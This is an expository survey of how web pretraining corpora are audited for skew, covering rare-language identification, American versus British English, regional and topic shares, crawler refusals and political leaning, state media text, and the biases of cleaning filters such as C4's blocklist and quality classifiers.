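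In *Identifying Rare Languages in Common Crawl Data is a Needles-in-a-Haystack Problem* (2025), Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues look for a few chosen languages at a time and use as little computing as possible on everything else. Their program can filter a whole crawl in two hours, and they used it to build corpora for several French-based Creoles. The number of languages in a corpus can be misleading, though. *DCAD-2000* (2025) covers 2,282 languages but classes only 155 as having a high or medium amount of data.

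### Testing language identifiers on web text

In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) built a language identification test from web text. For each language, they used three language identifiers to select documents from two Common Crawl crawls, taking up to 1,000 per identifier from each crawl, and added more documents from an existing multilingual corpus. More than eighty volunteers, mostly language researchers, then highlighted the lines in their own language.

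After removing very short lines and stray English ones, the team had 373,230 lines in 109 languages and varieties, 78 of them with at least 100 lines. Only about an eighth of the lines had more than one annotator, and on those lines the annotators gave conflicting labels 3.2% of the time.

The researchers scored eight identifiers by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). They calculated F1 separately for each language and averaged the results, so small languages count as much as large ones. The last column gives the scores on FLORES+, a collection of professionally translated sentences.

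| Identifier | CommonLID, all 109 languages | CommonLID, languages it covers | Languages covered | FLORES+, languages it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLD2 | 49.5 | 79.3 | 68 | 87.8 |
| fastText | 49.3 | 72.6 | 74 | 92.2 |
| GlotLID | 60.4 | 68.6 | 96 | 96.5 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 47.4 | 68.0 | 76 | 90.4 |
| CLD3 | 34.3 | 66.2 | 55 | 71.5 |
| pyFranc | 39.3 | 61.3 | 70 | 80.4 |
| FUN-LangID | 46.4 | 57.8 | 86 | 86.2 |
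| AfroLID | 9.2 | 43.5 | 23 | 67.9 |

CLD2, which Common Crawl uses for its language statistics, scores highest on the languages it covers, but GlotLID scores highest across all 109 languages because an identifier gets zero on any language it doesn't cover. Every identifier scores lower on CommonLID than on FLORES+. The two tests include different languages, which may explain part of the drop, but GlotLID's fall from 96.5 to 68.6 suggests that clean translated sentences like those in FLORES+ are a poor substitute for web text.

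General-purpose language models did not solve language identification in 2025. In a combined test of 1,351 languages, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 70.3 and GlotLID scored 90.0, although GlotLID had an advantage because much of the test, like its own training data, came from Bibles. On 76 better-resourced languages, GPT-5 scored 91.8 and GlotLID 93.5, a much smaller gap. Newer models may do better, but running one over billions of pages would cost far more than running a small classifier.

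Identifiers probably do worse on a full crawl than on CommonLID. CommonLID contains only documents found with existing identifiers, so it leaves out text that all of them miss. Rare languages also make up a much larger share of CommonLID than of the web. Its average language has about 3,400 lines, or 0.9% of the total, which makes it roughly 900 times as common as the language in the base-rate example. An identifier with a good F1 score on CommonLID can therefore still be wrong about most of the pages it labels as a rare language in a crawl of billions of pages.

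### Links from volunteers

Common Crawl's Web Languages project tries to improve language coverage by collecting seed addresses from volunteers, who sort them into categories such as news, government, and culture and history. According to Common Crawl's *October/November 2025 Newsletter* (2025), volunteers had supplied 5,535 addresses in 193 languages by November 2025, an average of about 29 per language.

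Common Crawl has not published a measurement of these links' effect. Skrenta (2026), in *Q2 2026 Update*, reports only that work on underrepresented languages continues. The language shares don't show an obvious effect either. Common Crawl listed September 2025 shares for some of the languages with donated links. By the following spring, according to Burkert and colleagues' figures, Basque had risen from 0.031% to 0.049% and Albanian from 0.047% to 0.053%, while Icelandic had fallen from 0.042% to 0.038%. Portuguese and Polish had both risen by more than a fifth, which a few dozen links can hardly explain. Most of the links were also in place before the earlier crawl.

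A better test would hold back a random half of the donated links for a few months and count how many new pages the crawler finds through the other half. Someone would have to check some of the languages by hand, since volunteers have also donated links for Sardinian, Chokwe and other languages that CLD2 can't label.

When it launched the project, Common Crawl (2024) also announced a plan to train a small classifier on annotations like those in CommonLID and use it to favour pages in rare languages when choosing what to crawl.

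### American and British English

Language labels don't reveal which varieties of a language a corpus contains, and even people find varieties hard to tell apart. In about 60% of the CommonLID lines with two conflicting labels, annotators had chosen two varieties of Arabic, such as Modern Standard and Egyptian.

English varieties are easier to count because many differences are in spelling. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms. Some pairs differ in spelling, like *color* and *colour*, and others are different words for the same thing. For each pair, they divided the count of the American form in a corpus by the combined count of both forms. A corpus with 800 uses of *color* and 200 of *colour* scores 80% American on that pair.

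They also wrote a program, DIALIGN, to pick up differences in grammar and phrasing. It breaks a text into every overlapping phrase of two to five words, discards phrases that contain names, and looks up how often each remaining phrase g occurs in American and in British books:

LR(g) = log₂(f_American(g) / f_British(g))

A phrase that is four times as common in American books as in British ones scores +2, and the reverse scores −2. DIALIGN gives more weight to phrases with a large difference in frequency and to those that contain a form from the list of pairs. It then adds up the American and British evidence separately and reports each side's share of the total. On 1,500 news passages from HuffPost and the BBC, it identified the right variety 93% of the time.

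The researchers applied both methods to six pretraining corpora. The table gives the American percentages, and the British percentage is always the remainder.

| Corpus | Type of text | Tokens (billions) | American spelling | American vocabulary | American by DIALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus | books | 1.28 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 79.9% |
| Wikipedia | encyclopedia | 4.3 | 72.9% | 61.4% | 72.2% |
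| C4 | web pages | 156 | 75.1% | 67.0% | 73.7% |
| RefinedWeb | web pages | 600 | 77.3% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| RedPajama (sample) | mixed | 1.0 | 76.0% | 66.1% | 72.4% |
| Dolma (sample) | mixed | 10 | 77.3% | 67.8% | 75.1% |

All six lean American on every measure. BookCorpus leans furthest, so adding books will not automatically make a corpus's English less American. The spelling figures may be slightly too high, because the list includes pairs like *-ize* and *-ise*, and some British publishers, such as Oxford University Press, also use *-ize*.

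Nayeem and Rafiei used an even split between American and British English as their reference distribution, and all six corpora differed from it significantly. But a corpus in proportion to the populations of the United States (about 340 million) and Britain (about 70 million) would be 83% American, more than any of the web corpora. Including the people in India, Nigeria, Australia and elsewhere who learn English with mostly British conventions might bring the American share below half. A developer therefore has to decide whom the model is for before judging a corpus too American.

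Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, show the same bias towards American English. GPT-4o's tokenizer needs an average of 2.65 tokens for an American spelling and 2.77 for the British one. Where the two varieties use different words, the averages are 2.21 and 2.57. Eight of the nine tokenizers in the study favoured American spellings, and all nine favoured American vocabulary. Word length may explain some of this, since *colour* has one more letter than *color*. Developers also reuse each other's tokenizers. StableLM-2 comes from a British company, but its tokenizer splits every word on the list exactly as GPT-4's does.

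To test the models themselves for a preference, Nayeem and Rafiei wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the regional form and measured the average loss per token, which is lower for text that is more predictable to the model. They kept only pairs with equal numbers of tokens, so that the tokenizer couldn't cause the difference. All ten models had a higher loss on the British version. Five of them had only been pretrained, which is evidence that base models already favor American forms. In all five model families, the gap was larger in the post-trained version. This fits their finding that 76% of the regional forms in 21 public post-training datasets were American.

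The preference also appeared in the models' own writing. Ten models answered questions in about 50 words each, and DIALIGN classed between 66% and 79% of the answers as American when the prompt just asked for English. When the prompt asked for British English, GPT-4o's American share on encyclopedic questions fell from 79% to 45%, while StableLM-2's fell only from 74% to 70%. Some of the remaining American share is due to DIALIGN's errors, since its scores on the news passages imply that it mistakes about one in ten British texts for American.

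These tests found a lean toward American English in both the corpora and the models. None of them varied the pretraining data, so they don't show how much the models' preference would change if a developer added more British text.

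## Measuring the skew in sources and viewpoints

Two corpora can have the same share of English and still contain very different views, for example if one's English comes mostly from local newspapers and the other's from online shops and campaign groups. To find such differences, an auditor has to sort pages by something other than language, such as site, topic or political leaning, and compare the result with a reference distribution.

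### Sites and regions

Sites are the easiest to count because the archive records the address of every page. According to San Martín, the three most common domains in Common Crawl are Blogspot, WordPress and Wikipedia. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) also lists eBay, the European Union's europa.eu and the fan encyclopedias of Fandom among the most frequent. But an auditor can learn little about the whole corpus from a list of the biggest sites. In *Organize the Web* (2025), Wettig, Lo and colleagues counted the domains in a cleaned sample of 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl. They found 18,500 with more than 1,000 documents each and 14.7 million with fewer.

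Common Crawl publishes the share of pages under each top-level domain and groups the national domains by continent. The 2026 figures run to March.

| Address endings | 2015 | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com and .net | 76.47% | 48.68% | 44.95% |
| European | 4.69% | 28.61% | 29.70% |
| Asian | 0.81% | 7.16% | 8.89% |
| .org | 10.25% | 5.68% | 5.52% |
| South American | 0.51% | 2.18% | 2.97% |
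| North American | 0.84% | 1.36% | 1.59% |
| Oceanian | 0.85% | 1.66% | 1.48% |
| .edu | 3.34% | 1.08% | 0.87% |
| African | 0.17% | 0.48% | 0.61% |

Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people, but African domain endings account for only 0.61% of the pages. More than half of all pages have endings like .com that belong to no region, so 0.61% isn't Africa's true share. If those pages came from the same regions as the rest, Africa's share would be 1.3% (0.61 / 45.24). But that assumption is wrong, because most American sites use .com and are missing from the 1.59% in the North American row. Pages can also be placed by server location. A 2021 audit of C4 traced 51.3% of its content to servers in the United States, but an African newspaper may rent its server there.

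A single year's crawls can also misrepresent a country's usual share. The .uk share fell from 2.38% in 2021 to 0.77% in 2023, then recovered to 2.09% in 2024. The Brazilian and Australian shares fell and recovered in the same way. All three countries register most of their sites under double endings such as .co.uk, so the most likely explanation is a temporary change in how the crawler handled those endings. A developer who used only the 2023 crawls would have less than half the usual amount of British text.

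### Topics and genres

Identifying a page's topic and genre requires reading it, which is too slow for people and too expensive for a large language model across a whole corpus. Wettig and colleagues instead used large models to label a sample of pages, then trained small classifiers to reproduce the labels. Their system, WebOrganizer, sorts pages into 24 topics, such as health or history, and 24 formats, such as tutorial, personal blog or academic writing. One Llama model cheaply labelled a million pages, and a much larger one labelled 80,000 more accurately. They used both sets to train classifiers with 140 million parameters, which anyone can download.

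An audit by topic can't replace one by format. To measure how much the two overlap, Wettig and colleagues used *normalised mutual information*:

NMI(T; F) = 2 · I(T; F) / (H(T) + H(F))

H(T) and H(F) measure how uncertain the topic and format of a random page are, and I(T; F) is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The result is 0 if topic and format are independent and 1 if each determines the other, and it came to about 0.10. Automatic clustering, a common shortcut, mostly groups pages by topic. The clusters scored 0.46 against the topic labels but only 0.13 against the format labels.

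A random sample of a corpus is enough to estimate shares. With 10,000 documents, an auditor can estimate a share of 1% to within about 0.2 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 / 10,000) ≈ 0.002). This margin covers sampling error but not the classifier's errors, which are often larger. It's also best to weight documents by length, because mixing weights are shares of tokens.

One way to measure skew is to compare a crawl with the popular web. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, looked up the categories of the million sites that Chrome users visit most, using data from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Shopping sites were the largest group, at 18.6%. The researchers then sampled a billion tokens from a September 2025 crawl and found a similar range of categories and languages, except that adult sites were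 underrepresented and German pages overrepresented. By this coarse measure, the crawl represents the popular web fairly well.

Format labels can miss subtler differences in genre. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) scored about 13 million short passages from Dolma, an open corpus of 3 trillion tokens, on twelve features of storytelling. These include conflict, causal links between events, how firmly a passage is set in a particular time, and *focalization*, the degree to which a passage presents events through a character's eyes. Reddit posts and the old books of Project Gutenberg scored high on focalization and conflict and low on setting in time, while Wikipedia had the opposite profile.

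So a developer who adds books changes the kind of narrative in the mixture as well as its vocabulary and facts, but choosing sources gives only crude control over narrative. The features' standard deviation within a single source was 96% of that in the whole sample, and within a single format it was 89%. Source therefore accounts for only about 8% of the variance (1 − 0.96²), and format for about 21%. Johnson and colleagues deliberately oversampled narrative passages, so their data don't show how much of Dolma is narrative.

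### Which sites refuse the crawlers

A crawl can begin as a fair sample of the popular web and become skewed as some kinds of site drop out. Since OpenAI announced in August 2023 that its crawler, GPTBot, would obey robots.txt, many site owners have used that file to refuse AI crawlers. In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti fetched the robots.txt files of the million most visited sites and counted how many refused each crawler entirely.

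| Crawler | Operator and purpose | Share of the million sites that refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI, training | 10.6% |
| CCBot | Common Crawl, the archive | 9.5% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic, training | 9.1% |
| Google-Extended | Google, AI use | 8.9% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI, users' requests | 6.5% |
| Claude-Web | Anthropic, users' requests | 6.1% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity, AI search | 6.0% |
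| Googlebot | Google, ordinary search | 4.0% |

The refusal rate rises with a site's popularity, and 25.2% of the thousand most visited sites refuse GPTBot. The rate also varies by type of site. Over 14% of news, politics and entertainment sites refuse it, compared with 9.0% of education sites and 4.0% of shopping sites.

For political leaning, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used two other sets of sites. The first is 3,668 news outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check, a rating organisation, has graded for leaning and factual accuracy. The second is about 15,200 domains from an earlier study, which matched Twitter accounts to American voter registrations and scored each domain from −1 (shared only by Democrats) to +1 (shared only by Republicans). Domains scoring below −0.5 or above +0.5 count as hyperpartisan. Each percentage below is a share of the group named in its row.

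| Group of sites | Share of the group that refuses GPTBot |
|---|---|
| All rated news outlets | 34.2% |
| Outlets rated neutral | 58.0% |
| Outlets rated left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Outlets rated right-leaning | 4.1% |
| Outlets with high factual accuracy | 55.4% |
| Outlets with mixed factual accuracy | 8.4% |
| Outlets with low factual accuracy | 3.7% |
| Domains with a balanced audience | 18.5% |
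| Domains with a mostly Democratic audience | 7.3% |
| Domains with a mostly Republican audience | 7.0% |

This pattern didn't exist three years earlier. In September 2022, 2.6% of domains with balanced audiences and 3.0% of those with skewed audiences refused CCBot.

A refusal of GPTBot doesn't in itself remove anything from Common Crawl. *The Washington Post*, *Le Monde* and several other newspapers allow OpenAI, with which they have licensing deals, to crawl them but refuse other AI crawlers. Refusals of CCBot are similarly lopsided, though. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) found that, among sites with a valid robots.txt file, between 40% and 50% of reputable news sites refused CCBot, compared with fewer than 5% of misinformation sites. Among the same sites, 60.0% of the reputable ones and 9.1% of the misinformation ones refused at least one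 of 63 AI crawlers. Many misinformation sites have no such file. Across all the working sites in the study, the shares refusing at least one crawler were 57.8% (1,908 of 3,299) and 6.7% (45 of 672).

Both studies use ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, so they don't independently confirm which outlets are accurate. The lower refusal rate of politically one-sided sites doesn't depend on those ratings, because the audience scores come from a different source.

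Robots.txt also covers only some of the restrictions that sites impose. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite an earlier count by Shayne Longpre and colleagues in which robots.txt put 5% of C4 off limits, but counting the sites' terms of service raised that to 45%.

### How the refusals have changed FineWeb

FineWeb is a web corpus that Hugging Face builds from Common Crawl's English pages, with a separate release for each crawl. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared a release from 2020 with one from 2025. Text from outlets with high factual accuracy fell from 0.46% to 0.26% of the tokens, a relative drop of more than 40%.

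Using the audience scores, they found that the share of hyperpartisan domains rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. They also report that hyperpartisan left content rose from 18.9% to 22.4% and hyperpartisan right content from 19.3% to 24.8%. They don't say what the content percentages are shares of, but the base is most likely the text from rated or scored sites. It can hardly be all of FineWeb, since hyperpartisan content would then make up almost half of it.

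If so, the refusals could account for most of the first increase. Suppose that 27.7% of the text from scored domains is hyperpartisan, and that 7% of the hyperpartisan domains and 18.5% of the balanced ones then withdraw. The new hyperpartisan share is

0.277 × 0.93 / (0.277 × 0.93 + 0.723 × 0.815) ≈ 30.4%

The observed figure is 31.0%. The calculation treats all domains as equally large and uses refusals of GPTBot in place of refusals of CCBot, so the close match is partly luck. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti make no claim about the cause. Their discussion section gives much bigger increases since 2023, of 54.6% for hyperpartisan left domains and 43.5% for right ones, but these don't follow from the results they present.

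Educational quality did not fall, though Bouchaud and Ramaciotti thought it might. Over 20% of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, collected before 2024 came from domains that now refuse CCBot. They sampled 10,000 pieces of text from every FineWeb release since 2015 and scored them with the classifier that Hugging Face used to select FineWeb-Edu. The share of tokens above its threshold rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. The classifier scores how educational a text appears to be, so it may not detect a loss of accurate news reporting. But the result is evidence that refusals are not making the crawl worse in every respect.

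### Left-leaning and right-leaning documents

A site's political leaning is only a rough guide to the text on it, since partisan outlets also publish football results and neutral ones also publish opinion columns. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues therefore classified individual documents. They chose three open models whose training data don't overlap (Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia) and randomly sampled each model's training text, excluding code, mathematics and languages other than English.

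The samples come from *reservoir sampling*, which needs only one pass over a corpus and no knowledge of its size. The program keeps the first N documents. It then adds each later document, the nth, with probability N/n, replacing a random document in the sample. Every document therefore has the same chance of being in the final sample. N was 500,000 for Dolma 3, the main pretraining corpus of Olmo 3, and 200,000 for most of the other corpora.

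Two mid-sized language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, then labelled each document left, right or neutral. If only one model's label was neutral, the other model's label was used. If one label was left and the other right, Gemma's was used. "Neutral" includes both centrist texts and texts with no politics in them, but a check of the topics showed that nearly all the neutral documents had no politics in them.

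| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
| Preferred and rejected answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

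The Pile, which combines many curated sources, has a higher ratio than RefinedWeb, which contains only web text. The two corpora also differ in age and cleaning, so the added sources may not be the cause. Still, this comparison gives no evidence that a mixture of curated data is more politically balanced than web text.

The classifier makes many mistakes. On 2,923 news articles that people had rated, it identified 59% of the left-leaning ones and 75% of the right-leaning ones, and labelled most of the rest neutral. This suggests that the true left-to-right ratios are higher than the measured ones. But it also labelled 14% of the neutral articles as left or right. That error rate must be much lower on ordinary web pages, because only 6% of Dolma 3 received a political label. Even so, if the classifier wrongly gave a political label to just 2% of neutral pages, about a third of the "political"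 documents in Dolma 3 would be errors. The classifier did better when Ceron and colleagues tested it on documents from the Dolma corpus, but that test included no neutral documents, so it couldn't measure this kind of error. The results are therefore fairly reliable for the direction of the skew, but not for the exact ratios.

One check, which needed no classifier, was a count of documents from 94 well-known American news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 85.9% of these documents in RefinedWeb and 84.6% in Dolma 3. But 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) lean left, so most of this imbalance comes from the list itself.

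Ceron and colleagues find about twice as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones, while Bouchaud and Ramaciotti find similar amounts of text from hyperpartisan left and right sites. These findings can both be true because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti count a domain as hyperpartisan left if mainly Democrats share it, whatever it publishes. In FineWeb text from such domains, the distinctive word pairs include *student* with *Yale* and *grants* with *NIH* (the American medical research agency), which suggests that university and science sites are among them. On the right, the pairs include *Jesus* with *God*, which suggests church sites. A classifier that reads documents would label much of this text neutral. The studies also differ in that one follows a change over five years and the other describes each corpus at a single time.

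### Do models take on the leanings of their data?

To compare data with models, Ceron and colleagues measured the positions of both on eight policy issues. For the data, GPT-5.4-mini judged whether each political document supported or opposed a policy, and the stance of the corpus was

stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

In RefinedWeb, for example, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, so the stance is (839 − 217) / (839 + 217), or 0.59. To measure the models' stances, the researchers used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. They used 72 versions of each statement and collected 30 answers to each version, so that a model's stance wouldn't depend on one choice of words.

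They then correlated each model's eight stances with the eight stances of its training data. The correlation averaged 0.88 over seven pairs of model and dataset. It ranged from 0.91 to 0.96 for the five pairs involving Olmo 3 and was 0.88 for Falcon 2. Pythia often gave invalid answers, and its correlation of 0.66 was not statistically significant. The two correlations for the Olmo 3 base model, 0.92 and 0.91, were nearly as high as those after post-training, so the pattern seems to be present from pretraining onward.

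This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Ceron and colleagues stress that a correlation doesn't show what would happen if a developer changed the data. The correlation can also be high simply because the model and the corpus both lean left. Four of the policies are ones that the left tends to support, such as a larger welfare state, and four are ones that it tends to oppose, such as stricter limits on migration. Any model or corpus that leans left on everything will therefore have positive stances on the first four and negative ones on the others. A hypothetical model with a stance of exactly +0.2 on the first four and −0.2 on the rest would have a correlation of 0.91 with the published counts for RefinedWeb, higher than Falcon 2's, even though its stances would reflect nothing about how RefinedWeb differs from one issue to the next.

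The pretraining corpora also resemble each other closely, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model's stances would match a corpus it was not trained on almost as well as its own. The study shows that the data and models lean the same way, but researchers need controlled training experiments to find out whether the data caused the models' lean.

### State media

Governments publish large amounts of news that is free to read and copy. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2, for state media websites. They used a public database to separate government-controlled outlets from editorially independent ones, such as the BBC.

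Among the English pages from state media, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, mainly because pages from independent outlets became rarer. State media of both kinds made up only 0.36% of English FineWeb in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying these shares gives a rise from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all English pages for controlled outlets, and a fall from 0.22% to just over 0.01% for independent ones. Most of that fall came after mid-2024, and Li and colleagues attribute it to publishers opting out of crawling.

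They applied the 2025 labels to every year, which affects the results because the database had just moved US government broadcasters, including Voice of America, from independent to controlled. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%. "Controlled" outlets also don't share one viewpoint, since the label covers both Voice of America and China's Xinhua.

In some smaller languages, state media supply much more of the text. They account for 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3% of the Turkmen pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. The shares are also high for Norwegian Nynorsk (7.7%), Māori (6.8%) and Scottish Gaelic (6.4%), but in these languages all the state-media pages come from independent public broadcasters. A developer who removed every state outlet to reduce political bias would also remove some of the best text in languages that have very little text.

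Counting by website misses text that other sites have copied. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 730,000 Chinese articles that the state had scripted or selected, then searched for long overlapping passages in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a corpus derived largely from Common Crawl. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

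Only 12% of the matching documents were on known government or news sites, so an audit by domain would have missed the other 88%. The two studies' figures are consistent, since 12% of 1.64% is about 0.2%, the share of Chinese pages that Li and colleagues traced to state media websites.

Waight and colleagues also tested whether such text can change a model. They continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an older open model, on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about the same topics, or on ordinary Chinese web text. All three made its answers in Chinese more favourable to the Chinese government, but scripted news had the strongest effect. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer was more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. This experiment is better evidence that the text causes the change than a correlation between a corpus and a model would be. But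 the model had seen little Chinese before and the added articles were concentrated, so the effect in ordinary pretraining is probably smaller.

Commercial models show a similar pattern. Nine people compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to questions about Chinese politics without knowing the language of each prompt. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. Across 37 countries that are each home to most of the world's speakers of their main language, models tended to describe a government more favourably in that language than in English if the country had little press freedom. Any organisation that wants to influence models now has a reason to publish text for crawlers to collect, so auditors should expect to find some text planted for this purpose.

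### Balance or documentation

Ceron and colleagues want developers to document what is in the data, so that others can trace a model's behaviour back to it and decide whether the model suits their purpose. They do not want developers to even out the left and right, because they consider true neutrality impossible and point out that giving every opinion equal room would mean including defences of Nazism. An equal split would also be an odd target for a model with users in many countries, because the classifier's instructions define left and right by the positions of the two main American parties.

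The argument for balancing the corpus is that most people who use a model will never read its documentation. Some of the skew also comes from how pages are collected rather than from what people have written. If neutral newspapers block the crawler more often than partisan sites do, the corpus misrepresents even the web, and a developer can correct this without deciding which opinions deserve equal space. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest adjusting the sampling to preserve the original make-up.

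A developer could correct for sites that refuse the crawler the way survey researchers correct for groups that answer less often, by giving each group a weight of 1 / (1 − refusal rate). Domains with balanced audiences refuse 18.5% of the time and hyperpartisan ones 7%, so their weights would be 1.23 and 1.08, and the developer would sample balanced text about 14% more heavily relative to hyperpartisan text. This works if the balanced sites that still admit the crawler resemble those that refuse it. They may not, since accurate news outlets refuse much more often than others. Weighting also can't recover the reporting of outlets that are missing from the crawl.

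Balancing viewpoints can also conflict with accuracy. Li and colleagues asked four older models which country various disputed territories belong to, and had them retrieve state media articles before answering. Answers were more consistent across languages when the articles came from all the rival claimants than when they came from only one side, but those answers also agreed least with Wikipedia. The models retrieved the articles rather than training on them, so the result may not carry over to pretraining.

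## Checking what the cleaning steps remove

Cleaning can skew a corpus even if the crawler reached every community fairly, because it discards most of what the crawler fetched. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) applied the C4 and FineWeb filters to pages from 2026 crawls. Of the pages that had passed language identification, 46.8% survived C4's filters and 33.2% survived FineWeb's. When filters remove this much text, even a modest difference between two groups' survival rates can greatly change their shares of the corpus.

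### Three kinds of filter

A *word blocklist* is the simplest filter. A program discards any page that contains a word from a list of banned words. For C4, Google took a public list of obscene words that was first used to keep them out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. The program ignores context, so it discards a court ruling that contains one listed word just as it discards a page of pornography.

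A *similarity filter* scores pages by how much they resemble a source that the developer trusts. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell trusted text (Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to) from ordinary Common Crawl text. In its basic form, such a classifier learns a weight wⱼ for each word j and gives a page the score

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σⱼ wⱼ · xⱼ)))

Here xⱼ is how often the word occurs on the page and b is a constant. Words that are more common in the trusted text get positive weights and push the score towards 1. Some developers keep every page above a threshold, while OpenAI sampled pages according to their scores. The Olmo 3 classifier works on the same principle.

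Another version trains a small language model on Wikipedia and measures its *perplexity* on each page, which is high when the model predicts the page badly:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σᵢ log p(wordᵢ | the four words before it))

N is the number of words on the page. CCNet, an early set of cleaning tools, sorts pages by perplexity and divides them into thirds.

The third kind is a classifier trained on a language model's *ratings of educational value*, which Hugging Face used to make FineWeb-Edu. A large model first rates a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for how useful each would be in teaching. The developers then train a much smaller model to predict these ratings, run it over the whole corpus and keep the pages that score at least 3. The large model's instructions therefore determine what counts as good text, and the small model learns to reproduce the large model's ratings, including any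 biases in them.

### What C4's blocklist removed

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) was the first thorough audit of a cleaned web corpus. Dodge, Sap and colleagues rebuilt C4 with different amounts of filtering, which let them isolate the blocklist's effect.

| Version of C4 | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages, no other filters | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All filters except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
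| All filters | 365 million | 156 billion |

The blocklist removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The removed documents averaged 1,400 tokens and the rest about 430, probably because a longer text is more likely to contain a listed word. The same rule would probably remove most modern novels if it were applied to whole books.

Dodge and colleagues then grouped 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. Among documents that mentioned different identities, the blocklist was most likely to remove those that mentioned sexual orientation. The team read 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" to be inoffensive, including some that discussed same-sex marriage. Most of the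 documents in this small sample were offensive or sexual, which is the kind of text Google wanted to remove.

To compare dialects, the researchers used a statistical model that assigned each document to its most likely variety of English. Other researchers had trained the model on 60 million American tweets, matched by location to census data on race and ethnicity.

| Variety of English | Share of documents the blocklist removed | Share of finished C4 |
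|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

These removal rates are very unequal, but the blocklist explains only part of the shortage of African American English. Based on the table, the dialect made up about 0.11% of the documents before the blocklist and 0.07% after it. It was already almost absent, either because the crawl and the earlier filters missed it or because its speakers mostly write standard English on websites. The model may also fail to recognise it outside tweets. Dodge and colleagues recommend against blocklists, but C4 would have contained very little African American English even without this one.

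The audit also found that Google's patent search supplied more of C4's tokens than any other website. Up to about a tenth of its patents were machine translations, because they came from patent offices that require languages other than English. American servers held about half of C4's pages. For every 1,000 of those pages, there were 34 on servers in India, 1 in the Philippines, 0.6 in Pakistan and 0.3 in Nigeria, although each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers. The researchers measured server locations only in the finished corpus, so the figures don't measure how much of the imbalance the filters caused.

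### Whose writing counts as high quality

A similarity filter can score some people's writing higher than others', even without a list of banned words. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) ran a copy of GPT-3's filter on articles from American high school newspapers. Student journalists everywhere write about similar things, so their articles were a reasonable way to compare places using similar kinds of text. The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas.

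In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended the test to 10.3 million websites and ten filters. They searched 24 crawls for "about" pages, where site owners describe themselves, and extracted each owner's interests, occupation and location. They then ran the filters on another page chosen at random from the same site. Because the filters' scales differ, they examined two cases for each filter, one where the developer keeps only the top tenth of pages and one where the developer drops only the bottom tenth. A filter with no topic bias would keep 10% of every topic in the first case and remove 10% in the second.

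| Trusted source and method | Topic it keeps most | Topic it removes most |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit links, classifier | news, 27% | homes, 21% |
| Reddit links, classifier | news, 32% | real estate, 20% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites, classifier | news, 28% | blogs, 21% |
| Wikipedia, classifier | universities and research, 26% | cleaning services, 22% |
| Wikipedia, perplexity | law, 24% | women's fashion, 24% |

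Much of what these filters measure as quality is therefore subject matter. Because people write about their work, filtering by topic also favors people in some occupations over others. The classifier in the first row would remove 33% of home inspectors' pages when it should remove 10%, and the one in the second row would keep 43% of game developers' pages when it should keep 10%. All five filters also gave slightly higher scores to pages by people in more prestigious occupations.

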